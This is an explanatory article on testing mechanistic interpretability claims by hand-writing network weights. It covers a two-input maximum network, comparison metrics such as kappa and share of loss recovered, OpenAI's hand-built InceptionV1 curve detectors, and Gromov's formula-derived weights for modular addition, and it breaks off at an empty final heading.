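# Rebuilding a neural network by hand from a mechanistic explanation

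## What it means to rebuild a network from an explanation

Rebuilding a neural network by hand is a way to test a claim about how the network works. Training sets the numbers inside a network without anyone choosing them, and knowing what task the network performs does not reveal how it performs it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to recover the method. They produce a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the algorithm a network runs and the parts that carry out each step. To test the explanation, a researcher can write a new network, or a new piece of one, that does only what the explanation describes, and then compare this rebuild with the original trained network.

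Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They think researchers have been weak on checking and have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. One check they list is to handcraft replacement parts, since a sufficient explanation should be enough to build them from. Doing this can expose gaps that a plausible prose explanation hides, because every weight needs a specific value.

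### Layers, features and circuits

A simple neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants (biases), and usually passes the results through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each result is the activation of one unit, or neuron, on the given input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

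A network that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough to write out in full. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, starts from two identities, max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t) and t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Together they give a network with one hidden layer of three units, which will serve as network A:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

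The first unit computes how far x₁ exceeds x₂, or 0 if it doesn't. The other two only carry x₂ through the layer, which would otherwise set negative numbers to zero. On the input (5, 3), the three activations are 2, 3 and 0, and the output weights 1, 1 and −1 combine them into 5.

Three units are easy to understand, but an image classifier has thousands, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, defines a feature more generally as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. The wider definition is needed because a single unit can respond to several different things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.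 In one of the essay's examples, a car-detecting unit takes input from window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part.

Olah and his co-authors argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The crudest edit is an ablation, which removes a part by setting its output to zero or to an average while the rest of the network runs as before. A rebuild is the most thorough, since it replaces every weight in the part under study.

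### From explanation to weights

Suppose someone trains a network to return the larger of two numbers, studies it, and comes to believe that it starts from x₂ and adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Testing that belief takes four steps.

The researcher first states an explanation specific enough to be proved wrong, including which quantities the network computes, where it computes them, and how it combines them. "It compares the two numbers" is too vague, because any working network could fit that description.

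The researcher then chooses the number of layers, the number of units and the fixed function, normally by copying the original network's architecture. A rebuild that can use a sorting routine doesn't support an explanation of how three ReLU units find a maximum.

The third step is to write the weights, which tends to reveal gaps in the explanation. The belief about x₂ and the excess of x₁ does not cover how x₂ gets through the hidden layer when it is negative. The person writing the weights has to add the pair ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which the original network may or may not use. Such additions are unavoidable, but they should be recorded, because a rebuild tests the explanation and the additions together. The person may also be tempted to adjust the weights until the outputs match. Doing this for long enough amounts to training the network by hand, and the match is then no longer evidence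 for the explanation.

Last, the researcher runs both networks and compares them, ideally on some inputs that played no part in forming the explanation.

One choice that affects how strongly a success supports the explanation is how much the experimenter may use the original network's weights. In a clean-room rebuild, the researcher writes the weights without copying or consulting the original's. The term comes from software, where programmers reproduce a product without seeing its source code. Olah and his co-authors list a "cleanroom reimplementation" among seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the hand-set network. The alternative is to take some numbers from the original and derive the rest. This is often reasonable, since an explanation may specify the form of a computation but not which of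 several equivalent settings the training run reached. But the numbers taken from the original may carry structure that the explanation does not account for. Even a clean-room rebuild is not wholly independent, since its author learned the explanation by studying the original.

Another choice is whether the rebuild runs alone or inside the original network. A standalone rebuild takes the task's inputs and produces its outputs. Splicing means putting a rebuilt part into the original network and running the whole. This may be the only practical option for a large network, because nobody can explain all of it. Splicing is stricter in one respect, because the later layers were trained with the old part, so the new part must produce its results in the same units and on the same scale. However, good overall performance may be due more to the untouched layers than to the new part.

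The replacement for part of a trained network can be a formula, a program or a description in words instead of weights. The general term for these is a substitute. Sharkey and his co-authors mention a version in which a person or an AI system reads a plain-language description of a component and predicts how strongly it will activate on new inputs. Substitutes are easier to write than weights, but they test less of the explanation. A program that reproduces a layer's outputs shows that the stated function is right, but not whether the kind of units in the original network could compute it in the way described.

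Researchers also compile simple programs into network weights to test interpretability tools. They know the explanation of such a network in advance, so they can check whether a tool finds it. This technique resembles a rebuild, but a rebuild tests the explanation rather than a tool.

### What to compare

Task accuracy is the easiest to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that a rebuild matches the original network. Both can be right 95% of the time and fail on different inputs. It is more informative to count how many inputs get the same answer from both networks, including wrong answers.

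Raw agreement needs a correction, though. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 paper on vision models, gives the arithmetic. Two systems that are each right 95% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with each other, are still both right or both wrong on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

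Suppose the original and the rebuild each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 inputs. If they share only two or three of those errors, they agree on about 905 inputs and κ is about zero. If they share 35, they agree on 970 inputs and κ is 0.68. Even with this 97% agreement, the rebuild doesn't reproduce 15 of the original's 50 errors.

The accuracies of two networks also limit how often they can agree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a paper on training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", gives the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy of the other. The paper's control is to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and check whether it agrees with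 the first teacher as closely as the first student does. A rebuild could be tested similarly. If it matches a separately trained network as closely as it matches the original, it has captured the task but perhaps nothing specific to the original. For networks that output probabilities, the paper also compares the full distributions over answers, which can differ even when the top answers match.

Even perfect agreement between two systems, including on their errors, does not show that they work the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which uses kappa to compare image classifiers with people trial by trial, gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output but work differently. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

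That is a reason to compare activations too, but networks with the same behaviour can have very different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU. Such a network computes hidden activations W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. This allows so much freedom that they could pick a solution to a small classification task whose hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. They also show that networks that compute different functions can have matching activations. There is less freedom under some conditions, such as when a network has to tolerate noise in its weights, because its activations must then reflect the structure of the task.

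A rebuild does not fail just because its activations differ from the original network's. The difference counts against the explanation if the explanation assigns particular values to particular units, and it matters immediately if the rebuild has to work inside the original network.

Comparing the weights themselves raises a simpler version of the same problem. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two changes that never affect what a ReLU network computes: reordering the units within a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In network A, for example, ½ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂), though every weight involved is different. Comparing weights therefore requires first pairing up the units and putting them on a common scale. After that, a resemblance is impressive in a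 clean-room rebuild, because nobody copied anything, but it is not evidence where the author took the numbers from the original.

### Share of loss recovered

For a part spliced into a larger network, researchers often report a single score. It rests on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In a language model this is usually cross-entropy: the lower the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, the higher the loss. The score is the share of loss recovered:

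(L_ablated − L_rebuilt) / (L_ablated − L_original)

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the three runs needed to compute this score, all on the same data: one with the original intact, one with the replacement spliced in, and one with the part ablated. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale when ablation sets everything to zero. A replacement that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reproduces the part perfectly scores 100%. A replacement worse than the ablation gets a negative score.

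Suppose the original network has a loss of 2.00, ablating the part raises it to 2.10, and splicing in the rebuild gives 2.04. The rebuild undoes 0.06 of the 0.10 increase, so it scores 60%. If a harsher ablation raised the loss to 3.00, the same rebuild would score (3.00 − 2.04) / (3.00 − 2.00), or 96%.

The effect of an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the part. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which overwriting a part can do harm. It deletes the information the part contributed about the input, and it may also insert false information, so that later layers receive a combination of values that never occurred together in training. They call the second effect spoofing. Setting a part to zero is especially likely to cause spoofing in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because every component adds its output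 to a shared running total that later components take as input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the intuition for why zero ablation is more aggressive than replacing a part by its average output. In that paper's experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

Li and Janson propose overwriting the part with whichever constant raises the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss by 11.1% as much as zero did, and by 33.0% as much as the average did. In the example above, zeroing the part raises the loss by 1.00. At the first ratio, the best constant would raise it by about 0.11, so a rebuild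 that raises it by 0.04 would score roughly 64% instead of 96%.

The choice of replacement value can affect other conclusions too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding backup components, which take over when others are missing. A ranking based on ablating one component at a time scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ranks components conditionally, was less sensitive to the choice, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of ablation.

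One way to avoid this problem is to drop the baseline and report only the rise in loss, which is 0.04 in the example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the splice cost. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which are trained substitutes that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their weights are learned, not written by hand, but the scoring works the same way. The paper's standard autoencoder raised GPT-2's loss by 0.081, from 3.958, and the loss of a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, by 0.238, from 2.967.

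It is hard to judge from the number alone whether 0.081 is a lot. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of raw losses. It also criticizes the share of loss recovered relative to zero ablation, because the ablated loss is so high that a very poor explanation can still score well. It suggests estimating how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. Splicing the paper's largest autoencoder into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. A percentage of loss recovered is therefore hard to interpret without the three losses used to calculate it and the kind of ablation.

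### Two networks for one maximum

The identity behind network A works equally well with the two inputs exchanged, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) happens to write it that way round. The result is network B:

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

Network A starts from x₂ and adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Network B does the same with the inputs swapped. Suppose the original is A, but a researcher misunderstands it and builds B.

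| Input | Hidden activations, A | Hidden activations, B | Output of both | A, first unit at zero | B, first unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (5, 3) | 2, 3, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| (−4, −2) | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Both networks are perfectly accurate and agree on every pair of numbers, so comparing outputs alone will never expose the mistake. Their hidden activations differ, but given what Braun and his co-authors found, that difference might be harmless. The weights show that the networks differ by more than the order or scale of their units, because A has two units that depend on x₂ alone, B has none, and neither reordering nor rescaling can change which inputs a unit depends on.

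Ablation makes the difference visible in the networks' outputs. With its first unit set to zero, A returns x₂ and B returns x₁, so on (3, 5) A gives 5 and B gives 3. However, the researcher has to look at individual inputs to see this. If x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from the same distribution, removing the first unit raises the average loss of both networks by the same amount, so comparing average losses would again show no difference.

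Splicing can also catch the error, depending on how much of the network is replaced. Replacing only A's first unit with B's gives the wrong output for (3, 5), 2 + 5 − 0 = 7. But replacing A's whole hidden layer with B's leaves every output correct, because the two networks have the same output weights.

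## Curve detectors in an image classifier, written by hand

Ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves. Researchers at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. By 2020 they had written the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, and *Curve Circuits* describes that network.

Curve detectors suited this kind of test. They are only a few layers from the image, so the researchers could follow the connections back to the pixels. Test curves of any size and angle are easy to draw, and detecting curves in photographs is hard enough that a working copy would be informative.

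### What the neurons respond to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations for each neuron. The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b, the fifth layer from the image. According to Olah and colleagues, they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away from that orientation. Other units in the network use curves to detect circles or spirals, but Olah and colleagues don't count those as curve detectors.

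The detectors respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours, although it matters little which colours they are. Olah explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that a difference in colour makes the boundary stronger, so the neuron responds to any difference. Changes in brightness and texture have little effect. The neurons also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, and the researchers had several hypotheses about why but favoured none.

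Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments in reply to some researchers who doubted that individual neurons detect anything as well defined as a curve. The first four arguments are about what makes the neurons fire, and the last is the hand-written network.

One of these uses feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly alters an image to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images reliably showed curves. Because the program made each change to raise the activation, the curves must help cause the firing rather than merely accompany it.

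Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one detector, without seeing its activations, and his labels agreed well with how strongly it had fired. The detector fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and on closer inspection many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves contained faint ones.

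Curves in photographs do not come with a known radius or orientation, so the researchers also drew their own. The best of these raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker responses. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that had activated one detector, that detector stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

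The other three arguments depend on the weights. The researchers could work out from the incoming weights how the neurons detected curves. They found that later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes used the detectors' outputs as expected. They could also write a working set of weights by hand.

### From edges to curves

The method's first stage uses Gabor filters, small striped patterns that fade towards the outside and respond to a line or edge at a particular angle. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarizes the later stages in his Alignment Newsletter. Gabor filters combine into proto-lines, proto-lines combine into lines and small early curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors. At each stage, the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape being built.

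A short stretch of any smooth curve looks almost like its tangent, the straight line that runs in the same direction as the curve at that point. A neuron can therefore detect a curve by responding to short segments with the right slope at the right places. In InceptionV1, the weights from one neuron in the previous layer to one curve detector form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector and a full one have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them.

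A simplified detector shows why this arrangement works. Suppose the previous layer has units for short line segments that are flat, rising to the right or falling to the right. Each outputs 1 where its segment appears and 0 elsewhere. The new unit should detect an arch using the outputs at the arch's left foot, top and right foot.

activation = ReLU(rising at left + flat at top + falling at right − falling at left − rising at right − 1)

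The three positive terms respond to segments that follow the tangent of the arch. The two negative terms penalize segments that cut across the arch, and the constant −1 keeps the unit inactive when only one segment matches.

| Input | Sum before the constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 | 2 |
| Pointed roof with no flat top | 2 | 1 |
| Flat line through the top | 1 | 0 |
| Rising line through the left foot and the top | 1 | 0 |
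| V shape | −2 | 0 |

The unit responds most to the arch, less to a pointed roof and not at all to a straight line. The real detectors behave roughly the same way, although they also respond weakly to some straight edges.

The real network also has negative weights. An early curve detector that faces the opposite way from the full detector inhibits it at every point along the curve. This is consistent with the early detectors also responding weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the full detectors in mixed3b do not. When an early detector is slightly rotated relative to the full one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better.

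This reading of the weights simplifies what the network does. Before the 5 × 5 step, InceptionV1 compresses the previous layer's outputs into fewer numbers and applies a ReLU to them. If V is the compression, W is the 5 × 5 step and x is the input, the network computes W·ReLU(Vx), ignoring biases. To get a single grid for each pair of neurons, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which gives WVx and, as they acknowledge, ignores the ReLU. The two expressions agree when all the compressed values are positive, but they can differ a lot otherwise. If a compressed value is −3 and its outgoing weight is 2, the network passes on 0, while the multiplied-out version passes on −6. Writing weights that work is therefore a useful check on an explanation that comes partly from these grids, because the running network includes the ReLU.

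### One pattern in many orientations

The ten detectors are approximately rotated copies of each other, and so are many of the neurons that feed into them. Rotating a detector rotates its incoming weights as well, which the researchers call equivariance. Explaining all ten detectors therefore takes less than ten times as much work as explaining one.

In the simplified example, a quarter turn clockwise changes the arch into a shape like a closing bracket. The left foot moves to the top, the top moves to the right, and the right foot moves to the bottom. Rising segments become falling, and flat segments become vertical. Detectors for all four orientations need 20 weights and four constants, which can all be derived from five weights, one constant and the rule for turning them.

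The reduction is larger in InceptionV1, which has more orientations and uses rotated copies in several successive layers. Shah says in the Alignment Newsletter that equivariance reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50, and Olah gave 80,000 Hours the same figure. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, so a 50-fold reduction would leave the equivalent of about 1,000.

However, the ten real detectors are only approximate rotated copies of one another, and their orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. A rebuild that relies on rotation therefore tests both the idea that the weights follow the tangent and the idea that differences between members of a family do not matter much. If a detector depended on some peculiarity of its own, a rotated copy of its neighbour would match it poorly.

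### A short program for 50,000 weights

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a talk, Olah (2020) describes writing a small Python program that filled in the weights of a neural network. The program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors. Most of these neurons are the filters, line detectors and early curve detectors that the final detectors need.

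The slides give two answers to the question of how researchers know they are not fooling themselves. One is the rebuild, and the other is an edit to the original network. When the researchers removed a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The rebuild tests whether the researchers know how to build a neuron, whereas an edit like this shows only that the neuron matters for a particular kind of image.

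Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that one author set the weights without looking at the original network and got a working curve detection algorithm. He calls this a "powerful validation" that at least this author understands the curve detectors. That author already knew the original network well. *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with the earliest understanding of how lines and edges make up curve neurons, and with the hand-written network, which Cammarata then expanded for the article. We therefore cannot tell from the rebuild whether someone who had only read the explanation could have written the same network.

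Using a program to set the weights makes it harder to get a match just by adjusting them, because a short program has far fewer settings than 50,000 separate weights. For example, if the program gives every curve detector positive weights along its tangent, changing the strength of those weights changes all the detectors together. The amount of protection depends on how many constants the program contains and how often its author revised them after seeing the results.

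The rebuilt network is also only a small part of InceptionV1. Olah estimated in the same slides that his team understood about 3,000 of the model's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. He also wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

### How closely the copies match

The researchers compared the two sets of detectors by measuring their responses to drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of both. Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic the original curve detectors." These fairly modest claims support the view that the tangent method is enough to produce detectors with the right general preferences.

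This test is easier to pass than it might seem. The explanation is mainly about radius and orientation, so a rebuild should do best on those two properties. The overall pattern of responses is also smoother than the details. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can alter the original detectors' activations by several standard deviations, and a rebuild could reproduce the broad pattern but miss these jumps. It would be interesting to know whether the hand-written neurons' activations jump in the same places, since nobody would have programmed that on purpose.

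A test on photographs would also need care, because curve detectors are silent most of the time. Two unrelated neurons that each fire in 11% of cases would both fire or both stay silent in about 80% of cases (0.11² + 0.89²). Comparing how strongly the neurons respond when at least one fires would be more informative.

Researchers could also compare the hand-written detectors with those in separately trained networks, to check whether the program captures anything specific to InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but they say their evidence that the same features form across models is anecdotal.

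### Colour and texture

According to Shah in the Alignment Newsletter, the hand-written detectors, unlike the originals, are not robust to colours and textures. That robustness is a large part of what makes the original neurons useful, because the rim of a cup against a patterned tablecloth is much harder to detect than an outline on a plain background.

A rebuild can pass a test with drawn curves and still fail in this way. Suppose the line units in the simplified arch detector respond only to dark lines on a light background. The detector would find black arches on white paper but miss white arches on black paper. A trained network could detect both by also using line units that respond to light lines on a dark background, but a test with only black curves would not reveal this difference between the networks. This example is invented, and the actual fault in the hand-written network may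 be more complicated.

The chain from Gabor filters to curves explains how the network detects shapes, but not how it ignores colour. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata studied how shape neurons gradually incorporate "texture and cosmetic neurons" from layer to layer, so the researchers knew that the original used more than lines and curves. The rebuild is probably less robust partly because it lacks these extra inputs, but a convincing test would add them to the program and check whether the weakness goes away.

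The smaller weights are another possible source. Olah and colleagues say that they saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the circuit, "although there are many smaller weights we don't understand the role of." Each may have little effect alone, but many could matter together. A rebuild that leaves them out and still detects drawn curves shows that they are unnecessary for that task, but they could still help with difficult photographs.

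The same essay concludes that any second kind of stimulus that makes the neurons fire must be rare or produce weaker activations, but it acknowledges that its arguments do not fully rule one out. The comparison on drawn curves cannot settle whether one exists, because all the inputs are curves. To look for one, a researcher could run both sets of detectors on a large collection of photographs and pick out the images where the original fires and the copy does not. Many of these would probably be ordinary curves with difficult colours or textures. The remaining images might reveal a function that the explanation had missed.

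### Putting the part back

Olah said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that his team understood some parts of networks well enough to start with every weight at zero, write the weights by hand, and get a network that does the same thing as the original part. He said researchers can even splice the hand-written part into an existing network in place of the original. He regarded this as a very high standard for understanding a system.

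Olah was speaking about parts of networks in general, but the curve circuit seems the natural example, since he said later in the interview that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. His answer is good evidence that splicing is possible, but he gave no accuracy or loss figures for a spliced network in it, so we can't tell from it how much of the original performance survives.

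The weakness with colour and texture is a reason to want those figures, because InceptionV1 classifies photographs and a spliced detector would constantly receive the inputs on which the hand-written version is less reliable. Later neurons for circles and spirals would then get a weaker signal or none. The effect on accuracy could still be small, because ten neurons are a tiny fraction of the network and the classifier may have other ways to recognize the same object. Measuring accuracy with the ten neurons ablated would show how much the rebuild could affect it. Checking the later neurons that use curves would also help, because a fault should be visible there even if the final classification stays the same.

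### Curves spread across several neurons

The rebuild reproduces a family of individual neurons, but later work suggests that this family does not do all of the layer's curve detection. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. These can find features that are spread over several neurons. For mixed3b, Gorton used the branch where curve detectors are concentrated and allowed eight times as many features as neurons.

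Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the original family by responding to curves at orientations that had no dedicated neuron. Gorton tested the features the way the OpenAI researchers had tested the neurons, by drawing curves with different radii and orientations and measuring the responses.

The OpenAI researchers had already found "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, and thought that these helped to cover the missing angles. Gorton examined one such neuron and found that three features accounted for most of it. Two each detected a single curve, and the third was still a double curve detector. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum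 activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features rose. We would expect this if the neuron carried two curve features that the first autoencoder had not fully separated.

Neurons in the earlier layers also mix features. The OpenAI researchers had tried and failed to categorize one neuron in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. A program that gives every early neuron a single feature could still produce good curve detectors, but it would arrange the information differently from the original.

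These findings don't contradict the explanation of the ten neurons. The autoencoder recovered features much like them, and the hand-written network still shows that the tangent method can produce such detectors. But the new features do limit what the rebuild can be said to cover. A standalone copy of the ten neurons would respond poorly to curves in the gaps, even though the original layer has information about them. This omission might go unnoticed in a spliced copy, because the double curve neurons and others would keep their original weights.

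Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents its results as examples, without arguing systematically that they are typical. The paper relies mainly on what the features respond to and does not trace the weights that produce the new curve detectors. Tracing them would test the explanation in *Curve Circuits*. If it is right about the whole layer, these weights should show the familiar pattern along the tangent, rotated to fill each gap.

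Anyone who tries this will have to check which version of InceptionV1 they are using. Gorton found that a popular PyTorch copy of the model had small differences in one normalization step that significantly changed the network's behaviour. A hand-written part could fail in such a copy even if it worked in the network that the OpenAI researchers studied.

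## Modular addition with weights computed from a formula

Adding two numbers modulo p has only p² possible inputs, few enough to check them all, whereas nobody can compare two curve detectors on every possible photograph. A single formula gives every weight in the network, and algebra shows why it works.

Adding modulo p means adding the numbers as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Clocks work modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

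Waves suit this task for two reasons. The wave cos(2πka/p), where the frequency k is a whole number, has the same value when a increases by any multiple of p. Multiplying two waves also adds their angles, since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). A network that can multiply waves can therefore add modulo p without checking whether the sum has passed p.

### The weights and why they work

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) wrote down a full set of weights for a network that does modular addition. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorized its training examples.) The network is simpler than the small transformer that other researchers had already trained on this task and reverse-engineered. It has one hidden layer and no biases, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It has one input for each possible value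 of a and one for each possible value of b. Only the two inputs that match a and b are switched on, so each neuron adds one weight for a to one weight for b and squares the result. The network has one output for each possible answer c, and its answer is the c with the highest output.

Each neuron has a frequency k and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which shift its waves sideways. Writing w for 2πk/p, its weights are:

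- from input a: cos(wa + φ₁)
- from input b: cos(wb + φ₂)
- to output c: cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂)

Gromov assigns the frequencies in order and draws the phases φ₁ and φ₂ at random. The phase of the output wave has to be φ₁ + φ₂.

To see why, let A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. Squaring gives:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The useful term is cos(A + B), because it depends on a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives:

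cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) × cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂)

The first part no longer contains phases, so every neuron with this frequency contributes the same amount to it. The second part and everything produced by the other four terms of the square still contain phases, and they average out to zero over many neurons with random phases. This leaves ½cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.

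A single neuron can give a wrong answer the highest score. For example, with p = 5, a = 3, b = 4, k = 1 and both phases at zero, the two input weights are −0.81 and 0.31, so the square of their sum is 0.25. After multiplying by the output weights, the answer 0 has the highest score, 0.25, and the correct answer, 2, ties for the lowest at −0.20.

Eight neurons are enough to fix this if they cover every combination of φ₁ at zero, a quarter, a half or three quarters of a turn and φ₂ at zero or a quarter of a turn. The leftover terms then cancel exactly, and the scores add up to 4cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 2, now scores 4, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 1.24, and 0 and 4 score −3.24.

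### Several frequencies

Adding a second frequency increases the lead. For the same sum modulo 5, the values of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/5) are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The right answer is at a peak of both waves. Any wrong answer that scores fairly high on one wave scores low on the other, and all four wrong answers have the same total score.

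This matters much more when p is large. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the right answer scores 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than the closest wrong answer. Using a different single frequency doesn't help, because another wrong answer then scores just as close. Combining frequencies does help, because an answer that scores high at one can score low at another. The wrong answer that almost ties at k = 1 scores −0.9996 at k = 56. Summed over all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −0.5.

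One frequency is enough for perfect accuracy if nothing disturbs the weights. Eight neurons with k = 1 and the phases above would add every pair correctly modulo 113, with a lead of about 0.006. We therefore can't tell from accuracy whether a network uses one frequency or all of them.

### How wide the network has to be

With random phases, the leftovers cancel only approximately. The useful signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the leftovers grow roughly as the square root of that number, so wider networks are more accurate. Beyond one neuron per frequency, extra neurons only add copies of the same waves with different phases.

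In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) measured the accuracy of Gromov's weights for p = 97, averaging over 40 random draws of the phases. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy.

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy, squaring | Accuracy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 96 | 99.7% | 58.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
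| 384 | 100% | 99.9% |

Gromov noticed that the same weights work with ReLU but had no proof. Swaroop gives one, as does *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which shows that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the width grows.

The reason is that ReLU(t) = ½(t + |t|). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the t part cancels across neurons with different phases. This leaves |t|, which, like t², gives the same result for t and −t. They tested this by training a network with ReLU for p = 23, then replacing ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |t|, t² or t⁴ but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with t or t³.

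ReLU needs more neurons than squaring because each one is noisier. Swaroop calculates that a ReLU neuron's average contribution to the right answer is 0.28 times its standard deviation, compared with about 0.48 times for a squaring neuron. Matching the noise level should therefore take about three times as many ReLU neurons, which fits the table, where 96 ReLU neurons do about as well as 32 squaring neurons.

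### Comparison with trained networks

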